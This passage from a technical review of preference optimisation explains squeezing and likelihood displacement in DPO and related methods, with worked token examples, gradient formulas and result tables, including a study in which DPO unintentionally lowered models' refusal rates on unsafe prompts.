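| 2 | 65.2 | 51.5 |
| 4 | 69.3 | 60.5 |
| 6 | 66.7 | 54.3 |

Before DPO, the model was slightly worse, as expected after training on worse answers. After DPO, both judges rated it better, though by considerably different margins. The probability of the tracked responses also fell more slowly than in the standard run, and the favourite-token total ended lower.

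The remedy did less well in a later test on Pythia-410M (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026, *Gradient-Gated DPO*). The extra SFT did not protect the chosen response, whose log-probability fell by 12.2 during DPO, compared with 11.9 without the extra SFT. It did reduce the damage to the rest of the distribution, since the log-probability of unrelated responses fell by 20.3 instead of 27.6.

### Reducing the weight on unlikely responses

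Mouiche and Bahi instead shrink the negative weight when the rejected response is already unlikely. They multiply its log-ratio in the DPO loss by a gate,

$$g = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(s-\tau)}}$$

where $s$ measures how likely the rejected response is, $\tau$ is a threshold and $\alpha$ controls how abruptly the gate closes. One version takes $s$ to be the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, with $\tau = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 50$. The gate is then 0.99 at a mean probability of 0.2, 0.5 at 0.1 and 0.08 at 0.05. The other version uses the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, so that a few very unlikely tokens are enough to lower the gate. Training treats $g$ as a constant when it computes the gradient.

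With $a_w$ and $a_l$ again the two log-ratios to the reference model, the chosen response has a weight of $+c$ and the rejected one $-gc$, where $c = \beta(1-\sigma(\beta(a_w - g\,a_l)))$. Because $c$ depends on the gate $g$, the gate also changes the chosen response's weight. For example, if $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen response's log-ratio is 0 and the rejected one's is −30, ordinary DPO gives them weights of +0.0047 and −0.0047. With the gate at its minimum of 0.0067, the weights are +0.0495 and −0.0003. The update then barely pushes the rejected response down and pushes the chosen one up about ten times as hard as DPO does, so it is almost the same as SFT.

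The table shows how far log-probabilities moved during preference training of Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH. Cal-DPO is a variant that pulls the log-ratio of each response towards a fixed target.

| Method | Chosen | Rejected | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| SFT on both responses, then DPO | −12.20 | −23.26 | −20.27 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 |
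| Gated DPO, mean probability | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |
| Gated DPO, 10th percentile | +1.30 | −7.60 | −3.86 |

(The paper also lists a margin for the second row that does not match its chosen and rejected figures, so that row is less certain.)

Much of the improvement over DPO seems to come from moving the model less, since IPO and Cal-DPO achieve a good part of it by giving the scores a target. But IPO and the mean-probability gate separate the two responses by the same amount, 8.48, and the gate does much less damage to unrelated responses, which is good evidence that the damage also depends on how a method reaches a given margin.

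In the percentile version, with $\tau = 0.005$ and $\alpha = 50$, the gate never falls below 0.44, however unlikely the rejected response becomes. This version leaves almost half of the negative weight in place and still works about as well. The improvement therefore can't come only from switching off pushes on very unlikely responses, and a good part of it may come from the slower fading of the chosen response's weight.

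The drop in the chosen response's log-probability also varies a lot. On Anthropic-HH, ordinary DPO lowered it by 6.24 in Qwen1.5 7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA 7B. With gating, it rose in all eight combinations of model and dataset that Mouiche and Bahi tried. It is less clear whether the gated models write better text. Two GPT judges preferred them in 52.0% to 68.7% of comparisons, but the comparisons used only 30 prompts.

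Mouiche and Bahi also repeat the small classifier experiment with a gate that shrinks the entire step. Their account is hard to interpret because they describe the ungated step on an unlikely class both as extreme squeezing and as an almost frozen update. The four-city model shows the intended effect more clearly. With a gate of 0.1 on Perth, one step lowers Canberra's probability from 0.237 to 0.232, whereas without the gate it falls to 0.184.

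### A threshold for who gains and who loses

In reinforcement learning, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, derived a formula for which tokens gain. If training applies a weight $A$ to the sampled token $s$ with a small step size $\eta$, the probability of any other token $i$ changes by about

$$\Delta p_i \approx \eta\, A\, p_i\,\big(C - p_s - p_i\big), \qquad C = \sum_j p_j^2$$

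$C$ is the probability that two independent draws from the model give the same token, so it is high for peaked distributions and low for flat ones. When the weight is negative, another token gains probability if the sum of its probability and the target's exceeds $C$, and loses probability otherwise.

For the four cities, $C$ is 0.479. Sydney's probability alone exceeds this, so pushing Sydney down raises all the others. Perth and Sydney add up to 0.676, so pushing Perth down raises Sydney. It lowers Canberra, because Perth and Canberra add up to only 0.269. The rule gives the right direction for every entry in the table of negative steps, but it can fail for steps as large as 1. By the rule, raising Canberra should slightly raise Melbourne, but a step of 1 lowers Melbourne from 0.087 to 0.083.

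YSS and colleagues call a sampled token a peak if its probability is at least $C$ and a valley if it is below. Their entropy formula shows that negative weights on valley tokens lower the entropy, while negative weights on peak tokens tend to raise it. Positive weights have the opposite effects. For example, reinforcing an unlikely token that led to a correct answer tends to flatten the distribution because it takes probability from the most likely token.

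One experiment examined these effects by training SmolLM3 3B on maths problems four times, each time keeping only one of the four kinds of update.

| Updates kept | Entropy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Positive weights on peak tokens | Fell | Stable, but improvement soon stopped |
| Positive weights on valley tokens | Rose | Collapsed into increasingly random text |
| Negative weights on peak tokens | Rose | Collapsed into increasingly random text |
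| Negative weights on valley tokens | Fell | Often improved early, then collapsed into confident, repetitive text |

The last row shows the squeezing effect in reinforcement learning. The early improvement means that pushing down unlikely tokens isn't always harmful. If the model's most likely continuation is good and the unlikely one is a mistake, it is useful to concentrate probability on the most likely one.

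Removing negative updates on unlikely tokens can also destabilize training. Many reinforcement learning methods use clipping, which ignores a token once its probability has moved too far since the model sampled it. The probabilities of unlikely tokens vary most in relative terms, so clipping affects these tokens most. When YSS and colleagues tightened the clipping of negative updates for SmolLM3 on a question-answering task, training still collapsed and the entropy did not fall. They attribute this to the loss of negative updates on unlikely tokens, which would have held the entropy down.

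### Why negative updates can also preserve diversity

Experiments that train only on wrong answers have led to the claim that negative updates keep a model's outputs diverse. This is compatible with the squeezing effect because the effect of a negative update depends on how likely the output already was. Pushing down Sydney, a likely output, raises the entropy from 0.95 to 1.07, while pushing down Perth, an unlikely one, lowers it from 0.95 to 0.73. Whether training preserves diversity therefore depends on how often and how hard it pushes down outputs like Perth.

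Reinforcement learning usually maximises the expected reward, $\sum_y p(y)\,r(y)$, which is a sum of raw probabilities rather than log-probabilities. The gradient of a probability is

$$\nabla p(y) = p(y)\,\nabla \log p(y)$$

The extra factor $p(y)$ shrinks the push on unlikely outputs. One step that lowers Perth's raw probability puts a weight of −0.032 on its log-probability and lowers Canberra's probability only from 0.237 to 0.235. The same kind of step on Sydney puts a weight of −0.644 on Sydney's log-probability and raises Canberra's probability to 0.302.

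On-policy training gets this factor through sampling. The code gives each sampled wrong answer the same weight on its log-probability, but the model samples Sydney about 20 times as often as Perth. Averaged over many samples, a weight of −1 on every wrong answer lowers Sydney's logit by 0.153, Melbourne's by 0.021 and Perth's by 0.008, and raises Canberra's by 0.181. One such step brings Canberra's probability to 0.298 and the entropy to 1.01. YSS and colleagues found that models sample valley tokens much less often than peak tokens. But a valley token still gets a full-sized push when it is sampled, so the protection holds only on average.

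Even on-policy, the entropy rises here only because the model's most likely answer is wrong. If Canberra already had a probability of 0.9, every wrong answer would be unlikely, and pushing them down would concentrate even more probability on Canberra. That would reduce diversity, though the loss would matter little in this case. Higher entropy isn't always an improvement either, since the experiments with negative weights on peak tokens produced random text.

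Offline preference training lacks this protection, because the loss in DPO uses log-probabilities and the dataset determines how often Perth is the rejected answer. Switching to raw probabilities wouldn't work for whole responses, because long ones are so improbable that they would get almost no push. Mouiche and Bahi's gate avoids this problem by using the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which doesn't shrink just because a response is long.

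### Which wrong answers are worth pushing down

Mathematically, wrong answers that the model is likely to give make better negatives. They also tend to be harder to tell apart from good answers, so their weight in DPO takes longer to shrink.

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, tested whether plausible mistakes make better rejected responses in maths. They used reinforcement learning to train a version of Qwen2.5 7B to write convincing wrong solutions. The training gave the highest reward to properly formatted responses that had a wrong final answer but reasoning that a reward model and a language-model judge rated highly. In one example, the reward model gave a convincing wrong solution 3.34, a correct solution 3.21 and an ordinary wrong solution −3.13. The convincing solutions usually relied on a false fact or a misapplied theorem within otherwise coherent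 reasoning, while ordinary wrong solutions more often contained visible lapses in logic.

Di and colleagues then applied DPO to three models that had already been through reinforcement learning. The chosen responses were each model's own correct solutions, and only the source of the rejected responses varied. The table gives recalculated averages over seven benchmarks, because the paper divides the sum of the seven scores by eight.

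| Rejected responses | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reinforcement learning only) | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| Ordinary wrong samples | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| From a model trained with a language-model judge | 44.2 | 36.6 | 25.7 |
| Plausible wrong solutions | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

Plausible wrong solutions did best on all three models, but they beat reinforcement learning alone by only 0.3 to 0.6 points. The paper's headline average improvement of 2.03% does not follow from its own results. Some individual gains are also less impressive than they look. On the 2024 AIME, which has 30 questions, the 7B model's score rose from 11.0% to 14.7%, or about one more correct answer.

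The stronger result is that ordinary wrong samples made all three models worse. The 3B model dropped the most, and much of its drop came from GPQA, a science benchmark with four options per question, where its score fell from 32.3% to 21.2%. That is below the 25% expected from guessing and may reflect a problem with how the model presents its answers.

Di and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 7B without prior reinforcement learning, and the results support the idea that plausibility matters. DPO with the full method raised the average over five maths benchmarks from 33.3 to 34.5. When they trained the model that writes the wrong solutions without the reward model's score in its reward, the average fell to 32.3, below the starting point. When they removed the requirement that the final answer be wrong, it fell to 27.0. A search for rejected responses that closely resemble good ones therefore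 needs a reliable check that they are wrong.

None of this tests the squeezing effect directly. Di and colleagues judged plausibility by a reward model's score, not by the probability that the model being trained gave each response. One Qwen model wrote all the plausible solutions, including those used to train Llama, which might never have written them itself.

Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, instead drew each rejected response for DPO at random from the wrong options to a question in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with four options each. They trained three models and had them write out the answer rather than pick a letter. The table gives the percentage of exact matches on 500 test questions.

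| Model | Before training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 56.0 | 68.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.5 | 77.5 | 63.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.5 | 57.0 | 64.0 |

DPO did worse than SFT on the two models that started with more medical knowledge and better on the one that started with less. Tanna and Jindal conclude that the value of a random wrong answer depends on how uncertain the model is at the start. A model that already rules out most wrong options learns little from seeing one of them rejected. The loss curves partly fit this account. Around step 400, the loss fell to 0.066 for Phi-3-mini and 0.030 for Qwen. At those losses, a pair has only about 13% and 6% of its starting weight. The loss then rose again and levelled off, which Tanna and Jindal interpret as a sign of collapse.

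The experiment can't show that randomness was the cause, because it didn't include deliberately chosen near-misses for comparison. Each DPO result also comes from a single run. DPO scored below SFT for all three models, including Llama, on a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words. Exam writers usually choose wrong options to tempt candidates, so even a randomly picked one may be fairly plausible. A fairer test would hold the questions and chosen answers fixed and vary only how probable the rejected answer is under the model being trained.

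## Why the chosen response can lose probability as well

DPO gives the chosen response a positive weight, so one would expect its probability to rise. If every logit could move independently, it always would. Suppose the two responses in a pair are single tokens after the same prompt, with weights of $+c$ and $-c$. Each push also moves every logit in proportion to its token's current probability, but these parts have opposite signs and cancel. The chosen token's logit rises by $c$, the rejected one's falls by $c$, and nothing else moves. For a small step,

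$$\Delta\log p(\text{chosen}) \approx c\,\big(1 - p(\text{chosen}) + p(\text{rejected})\big)$$

which is always positive. If Canberra is chosen over Sydney, a full step of $c = 1$ swaps the two cities' probabilities, taking Canberra from 0.237 to 0.644. Even if Perth is the rejected city, the paired step raises Canberra to 0.464, whereas the negative push alone would have lowered it to 0.184.

In training, the chosen response often becomes less probable too. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement, where the preference loss improves but the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on it. The loss permits displacement because it depends only on the gap between the two responses. That doesn't explain why displacement happens,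 since raising the chosen response's probability would also widen the gap.

### When the two gradients overlap

An update changes the model's parameters, and a change that makes the rejected response less likely may do the same to the chosen one. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the parameters. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show that a small DPO step with weights $+c$ and $-c$ gives

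$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w) \approx \eta c\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l) \approx \eta c\,\big(g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

This coupling is called gradient entanglement. The dot product of the chosen and rejected responses' gradients, $g_w\cdot g_l$, is large when the same parameter changes would make both responses more probable. The chosen response loses probability if the dot product exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, or equivalently, if the cosine of the angle between the gradients exceeds $\|g_w\|/\|g_l\|$. A cosine can't exceed 1, so a pair can lower the probability of its own chosen response only if the rejected response has the larger gradient norm.

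For example, suppose the chosen gradient has length 1, the rejected one has length 2, and the cosine between them is 0.6, so their dot product is 1.2. In units of $\eta c$, the chosen log-probability changes by −0.2 and the rejected one by −2.8, so the margin grows by 2.6 while both responses become less likely. If the lengths were swapped, both would become more likely, which is also a failure if training is meant to stop the model from writing the rejected response.

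Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected response's gradient is often longer than the chosen response's. When they trained Mistral 7B with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, the log-probabilities of both responses tended to fall. In *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) tracked $\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l$ while training Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct. It started positive and later turned negative, and the chosen response's log-probability rose slowly and then fell. This supports the approximation as a description of real training, but the approximation doesn't explain why the two gradients overlap so much.

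### The direction between two tokens

Razin and colleagues answer that question for single tokens. A language model converts the preceding text into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding $h$. Each token $v$ has its own list, the unembedding $W_v$, and the token's logit is the dot product $W_v\cdot h$.

If training changes only the unembeddings, the paired update moves only the two tokens' logits, as in the four-city example. Yuan and colleagues prove for this case that the chosen token gains probability, assuming that the model starts out evenly divided among some set of tokens. Ordinary training also changes $h$, and DPO moves it in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, from the rejected token's unembedding towards the chosen one's. Every token whose unembedding points that way gets a higher logit. Writing $\bar W$ for the average unembedding, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, the chosen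 token's log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

$$\|h\|^2\big(1 - p(y^+) + p(y^-)\big) + (W_{y^+} - \bar W)\cdot(W_{y^+} - W_{y^-})$$

The part with $\|h\|^2$ is the always-positive change from the beginning of this section. The rest can be negative and can outweigh it. The theorem of Razin and colleagues picks out what makes it negative. The chosen token's log-probability falls faster the larger this sum is:

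$$W_{y^+}\cdot W_{y^-} \;+ \sum_{z\neq y^+,\,y^-} p(z)\; W_z\cdot(W_{y^+} - W_{y^-})$$

The product $W_{y^+}\cdot W_{y^-}$ is large when the chosen and rejected tokens have similar unembeddings. The remaining sum is large when the unembeddings of other likely tokens point in the direction of the update, and those are the tokens that gain probability. The proof treats each hidden embedding as a free parameter, although a real network computes them all from shared weights.

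A model that learns to prefer "No" to "Never" can end up answering "Yes". Suppose the unembeddings of "No" and "Never" differ in only one coordinate, which runs from denial to agreement. "Never" is at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. The step from "Never" to "No" is therefore +1, towards agreement. If the hidden embedding moves by this step and the unembeddings stay fixed, the logit of "Never" falls by 2, the logit of "No" falls by 1, and the logit of "Yes" rises by 1.

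| Token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Yes | 0.10 | 0.46 |

The margin has grown by 1, so the DPO loss has improved.

Razin and colleagues observed the same thing in real models. Their prompts contain a statement and ask whether the model agrees, and each answer is a single token. After SFT on the chosen tokens, they ran DPO on one randomly picked prompt. The table shows the chosen token's probability before and after its largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

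| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" in several forms, another form of "No" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" |
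| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |

The largest drop, from 0.99 to 0.03, is one of the least worrying, because the probability went to variants of the same word. The vocabulary has separate tokens for "Yes", "yes" and each with a leading space. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. By that standard, OLMo's result for "No" over "Never" is catastrophic, because much of the probability went to the opposite answer. The chosen response's log-probability falls in both cases, so it isn't enough to tell them apart.

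The pattern also appeared without the initial SFT and with IPO instead of DPO. Each run used one prompt and one-token answers, so displacement can occur without interference from other examples and without long responses. Limited capacity is also an unlikely cause, since a model with 8 billion parameters should be able to store one preference.

### Measuring similarity across whole responses

Longer responses have a hidden embedding at every position, and overlaps between them add up. Razin and colleagues derive an expression with one term for each pair of positions. Some terms compare a position in the chosen response with one in the rejected response, and others compare two positions within the chosen response. Each term has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions. Most of these coefficients turned out to be positive in practice, so the paper sets them all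 to 1. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\text{CHES}(y^+, y^-) = H^+\cdot H^- - \|H^+\|^2$$

where $H^+$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings over the chosen response's positions and $H^-$ is the same sum for the rejected response. A higher score predicts a larger fall. This is the condition for gradient entanglement with summed hidden embeddings in place of the gradients, and it takes only one pass of the model over the data to compute.

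To test the CHES score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by it and took subsets of 512 pairs around five percentiles, from lowest to highest. They ran DPO on each subset separately. For each of the three models, ranking the subsets by CHES gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. Training on the highest-scoring pairs made the chosen responses much less likely, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs made them more likely.

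Response length explains part of this. More than 99% of the dot products between hidden embeddings were positive for Llama 3 8B on this dataset, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. If $H^+$ and $H^-$ both have norm 10 and their cosine is 0.8, the score is −20. If the rejected response is twice as long and $H^-$ has norm 20, the score is +60. In the pairs with the highest scores, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. The experiment therefore shows that CHES is a good predictor, but not how much of its success comes from similarity in content.

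Earlier, in 2024, Pal and colleagues proposed that the chosen response loses probability when only a few edits separate it from the rejected one. In tests by Razin and colleagues, edit distance did not predict this loss. The chosen responses gained probability in almost all subsets selected by edit distance.

Yuan and colleagues show that the chosen response can lose probability even when it differs from the rejected one by a single token. The updates to the text before that token cancel, and the update to the token itself works as intended. The problem arises in the shared text afterwards, where the update raises each token's probability in the chosen response and lowers the same token's probability in the rejected response, even though the two contexts are nearly identical.

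Suppose the model ends the sentence with a full stop with probability 0.9 after "Canberra" and 0.8 after "Sydney", and otherwise writes "and". The positive push on the full stop after "Canberra" is 0.1, because the model is already confident there, while the negative push after "Sydney" is 0.2. If the two contexts share their logits completely, the full stop's logit falls by 0.1 and that of "and" rises by 0.1, so the full stop after "Canberra" loses about 0.02 in log-probability. At first, "Canberra" itself gains about 1.41, enough to offset 70 such losses. But if training has brought the probability of "Canberra" to 0.99 and that of "Sydney" to 0.005, the gain is only 0.015, which is less than the loss on a single shared token.

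One test of this trained GPT-2 small to classify the sentiment of tweets. When the chosen and rejected responses were just "Positive" or "Negative", the chosen response became more likely. When both continued with the word "sentiment", its probability fell, and it fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for the differing words pointed in opposite directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost identical. One possible remedy is to train only on the words that differ, which requires weights on individual tokens.

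### Pushes that add up

The cancellation in a paired update works only while the two responses have the same context. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, gives the example of one response beginning "I think" and another beginning "I don't believe". Once the responses diverge, the model predicts each next word from different text. Each negative push then has its own squeezing effect, and these effects accumulate along the sequence.

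Ren checked this with a model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the one before it. He trained it on random sequences, so there was nothing to learn from the data. The predictions became flatter when all the weights were positive and more peaked when half were negative. He explains that a positive update raises the probability of one token and those near it, and that different examples raise different tokens. Negative updates all move probability towards whichever tokens are already most likely, regardless of their targets, so they reinforce each other.

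The same asymmetry would apply across a dataset. A chosen response gets a strong upward push from its own example and little from other chosen responses, which are mostly about something else. In a dataset of $N$ pairs, the rejected responses in the other $N-1$ pairs each push its probability down slightly. Together these pushes can exceed the upward one, particularly late in training, when the rejected responses have become unlikely and the squeezing is stronger. The experiment with 16 tokens supports the claim that the effect accumulates along a sequence more directly than it supports this account of whole datasets.

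Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, offer more direct evidence that training examples interfere with each other. After one DPO step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely, the rejected one less likely, and unrelated responses hardly changed. A response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more likely. After one step on a whole batch of pairs, many of the chosen responses became less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute this to similarities in meaning, which cause a change in one response's probability to affect the probabilities of others. Some of these effects are bound to conflict. For instance, if a phrase appears in the chosen response to one prompt and the rejected response to another, training acts to raise its probability in one case and lower it in the other.

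Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, had already found that the amount of data affects whether the chosen response loses probability. On a small artificial problem with few prompts, IPO raised the probability of the chosen responses and lowered that of the rejected ones. With more prompts and the same model, both probabilities fell, and responses outside the data gained probability instead. They concluded that a model needs enough capacity, relative to the number of preferences, to move the two probabilities in opposite directions.

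In their experiments with language models, DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses when they trained Pythia 1.4B on AlpacaFarm, but raised the probability of the chosen ones when they trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback. They suggest that the UltraFeedback responses are easier to tell apart because they come from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The larger model may also have helped. Both the model and the dataset changed, so the comparison can't separate these explanations, but it shows that DPO doesn't always lower the probability of the chosen response.

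These causes are compatible. In the single-prompt experiments, the overlap between two tokens was enough by itself to lower the chosen response's probability. In Kim's experiment, training on the pair alone did not lower that probability, but training on the batch did. A remedy that addresses only one cause may therefore work in one setting and fail in another.

### When the model stops refusing

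DPO often improves models on general benchmarks, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there. Razin and colleagues looked for harm where it would be easy to recognise. They used DPO to train two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, to refuse more.

Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model picked the better one. After training on these pairs, the models refused the training prompts less often than before.

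| Model | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on prompts that the models had not seen in training. Because the models already refused so often, both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. Training lowered the probability of the rejected refusal and, because the two were similar, of the chosen one as well. That probability went to answers that complied with the request, much as training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" had made "Yes" more likely.

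Displacement is the most likely explanation for the drop in refusals. Pairs in which both responses complied could also have caused it, since DPO gives one of those responses a positive weight. But the refusal rate also fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of refusals, where no compliant answer received a positive weight. The models had written all the responses themselves, so using on-policy data did not prevent the drop. On-policy sampling avoids pushing down very unlikely responses, but it can also produce more pairs whose responses are nearly alike.

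### Giving the chosen response more weight

The most obvious remedy is to increase the positive weight. Let the chosen response have a weight of $d_w$ and the rejected one $-d_l$. The conditions that Yuan and colleagues derive for general weights imply that, when the two gradients overlap, the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls if

$$\frac{g_w\cdot g_l}{\|g_w\|^2} \;<\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;<\; \frac{\|g_l\|^2}{g_w\cdot g_l}$$

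For gradients of length 1 and 2 with a cosine of 0.6, the ratio of the chosen response's weight to the rejected response's must be between 1.2 and 3.3 for the chosen response to rise in probability and the rejected one to fall. DPO's ratio of 1 is too low, so the chosen response falls. A ratio of 4 would be too high, and the rejected response would rise. Yuan and colleagues propose setting the ratio to $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$, here 2, which always meets both conditions unless the gradients are exactly parallel. But the calculation covers only one pair at a time, so updates on other examples can still lower the chosen response's probability or raise the rejected one's.

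Many methods instead add a supervised term to the loss, which gives the chosen response a constant extra weight. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's weights start at 0.05, so an extra 0.05 on the chosen response makes the ratio of its weight to the rejected response's 2, which is suitable. By the time DPO's weights have faded to 0.005, the ratio is 11, and an update on this pair would raise the probability of both responses. The supervised term works well at keeping the chosen response from losing probability, but over time it turns the method into SFT.

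DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds the extra weight only when it is needed. It subtracts a penalty inside DPO's sigmoid whenever the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model. In the form that Yuan and colleagues give, the scaled margin becomes

$$m = \beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \lambda\max(0,\, -a_w)$$

where $a_w$ and $a_l$ are again the log-ratios to the reference model. While $a_w$ is negative, the chosen response has a weight of $(\beta+\lambda)(1-\sigma(m))$ and the rejected one $-\beta(1-\sigma(m))$. With $\beta$ and $\lambda$ both at 0.1, the ratio is 2, and it stays at 2 as the weights fade. Once the chosen response is back above its reference probability, the ratio returns to 1. The penalty therefore acts as a soft floor.

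In the experiments on Reddit summaries, the chosen response became steadily more likely with DPO-Positive and with three methods that add a supervised term, including SLiC. But raising the chosen response's probability doesn't necessarily produce a better model. Gorbatovski and colleagues, for instance, got much higher win rates from ORPO after removing its supervised term.

Even when the chosen response gains probability, an unwanted response outside the training pairs can gain it too. Jian and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct for 11 × 12 and sampled 500 answers. They then trained the model with DPO on five correct and five incorrect answers, leaving out its most likely answer, which was not among the preferred ones. The correct answers became more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, but the omitted answer also gained probability. Their method combines SFT with DPO and adds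 a penalty when the rejected response's gradient has a larger norm than the chosen response's. The penalty targets the condition under which training on a pair can make its chosen response less likely, but a wrong answer that appears in no pair can still gain probability.

On the refusal task, adding a supervised term to DPO kept refusal rates from falling, but it raised them less than filtering the data did, possibly because for some prompts both responses complied with the request, and the supervised term trained the model to copy one of them.

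Ren and Sutherland's remedy, running SFT on both responses before DPO, is less suitable here. Ren notes in his thesis that it trains the model to imitate the rejected response, which is risky if that response is harmful. He suggests training on a variety of acceptable responses instead, so that the rejected one no longer lies in a region of such low probability.

### Removing pairs that are too similar

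If similar pairs cause the damage, developers can leave them out. Razin and colleagues ranked the refusal data by a length-corrected version of CHES and trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. The refusal rates no longer fell, and ended higher than with the supervised term. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but with more than that, the refusal rates dropped as they had on the full dataset.

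This is strong evidence about the cause, because the loss stayed the same and only the data changed. A practical drawback is that the method discards at least 85% of the pairs. It may also be more elaborate than this task requires. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant response tended to have low CHES scores, while pairs with two responses of the same type tended to have high ones. A developer could therefore use the judge's labels to select many of the same pairs, without computing embeddings. CHES would be more useful for general preference data, where no simple label shows which responses are too alike.

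Training on a separate set of human-labeled responses from many different models also avoided displacement. The chosen responses became more likely, and refusal rates did not collapse. So a developer can replace similar pairs with more distinct ones rather than just deleting them.

Discarding similar pairs also loses information, because the better of two good answers often differs in the detail that matters. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues for keeping them for this reason. Its method searches for small parameter changes that both raise the probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one, rather than only widening the gap between them.

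In *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, Lan (2026) instead adjusts the weight of the rejected response according to scores from a reward model. In one example, the chosen response scores 0.95 out of 1 and the rejected one 0.91. DPO uses only which response was preferred, so it would push down a good answer as hard as a terrible one. Lan reports better results than DPO on several chat benchmarks. However, the method needs a reward model, which DPO was designed to avoid. A small difference in reward is also not the same as a high CHES score, since two equally good answers can be worded very differently and two nearly identical ones can differ in a fatal error.

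### Does it go away in larger models?

The experiments described here used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and several used models from 2024 or earlier. Papers from 2026 still treat displacement as an open problem, but a measurement on a large current model would be stronger evidence.

The results so far don't follow model size closely, although larger models might be expected to do better because they can more easily represent two similar responses separately. Llama 3 8B had the largest drop in the single-token experiments and a larger fall in refusals than Gemma 2B. A useful test on a larger model would track the responses that gain probability as well as the chosen ones, because when "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, most of the lost probability went to other spellings of the word.

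## Weights on phrases and single tokens

Discarding pairs whose responses are too similar also discards the detail that makes one response better than the other. Training can instead keep these pairs and concentrate the weight on that detail. DPO cannot do this by itself because it gives every token in a response the same weight.

### One wrong word among eight tokens

For example, a user might ask for the capital of Australia. The chosen response is "It is Canberra, in the southeast." and the rejected one is "It is Sydney, in the southeast." Both cities are in the southeast, so the rejected response has only one wrong word. If each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, each response has eight tokens.

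A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so DPO's weight $c = \beta(1-\sigma(m))$ applies to each of them, with a plus sign in the chosen response and a minus sign in the rejected one. If the responses first differ at position $d$, the difference between their gradients is

$$\sum_{t\ge d}\nabla\log\pi(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t}) \;-\; \sum_{t\ge d}\nabla\log\pi(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})$$

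The sums start at $d$ because the gradients for a shared opening cancel. After $d$ the contexts differ, so the gradients no longer cancel, even for identical words.

| Tokens | Weight in the chosen response | Weight in the rejected response | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is | $+c$ | $-c$ | None, since the contexts are identical |
| Canberra / Sydney | $+c$ | $-c$ | Canberra gains and Sydney loses |
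| , in the southeast. | $+c$, after "Canberra" | $-c$, after "Sydney" | A true statement about Sydney becomes less likely |

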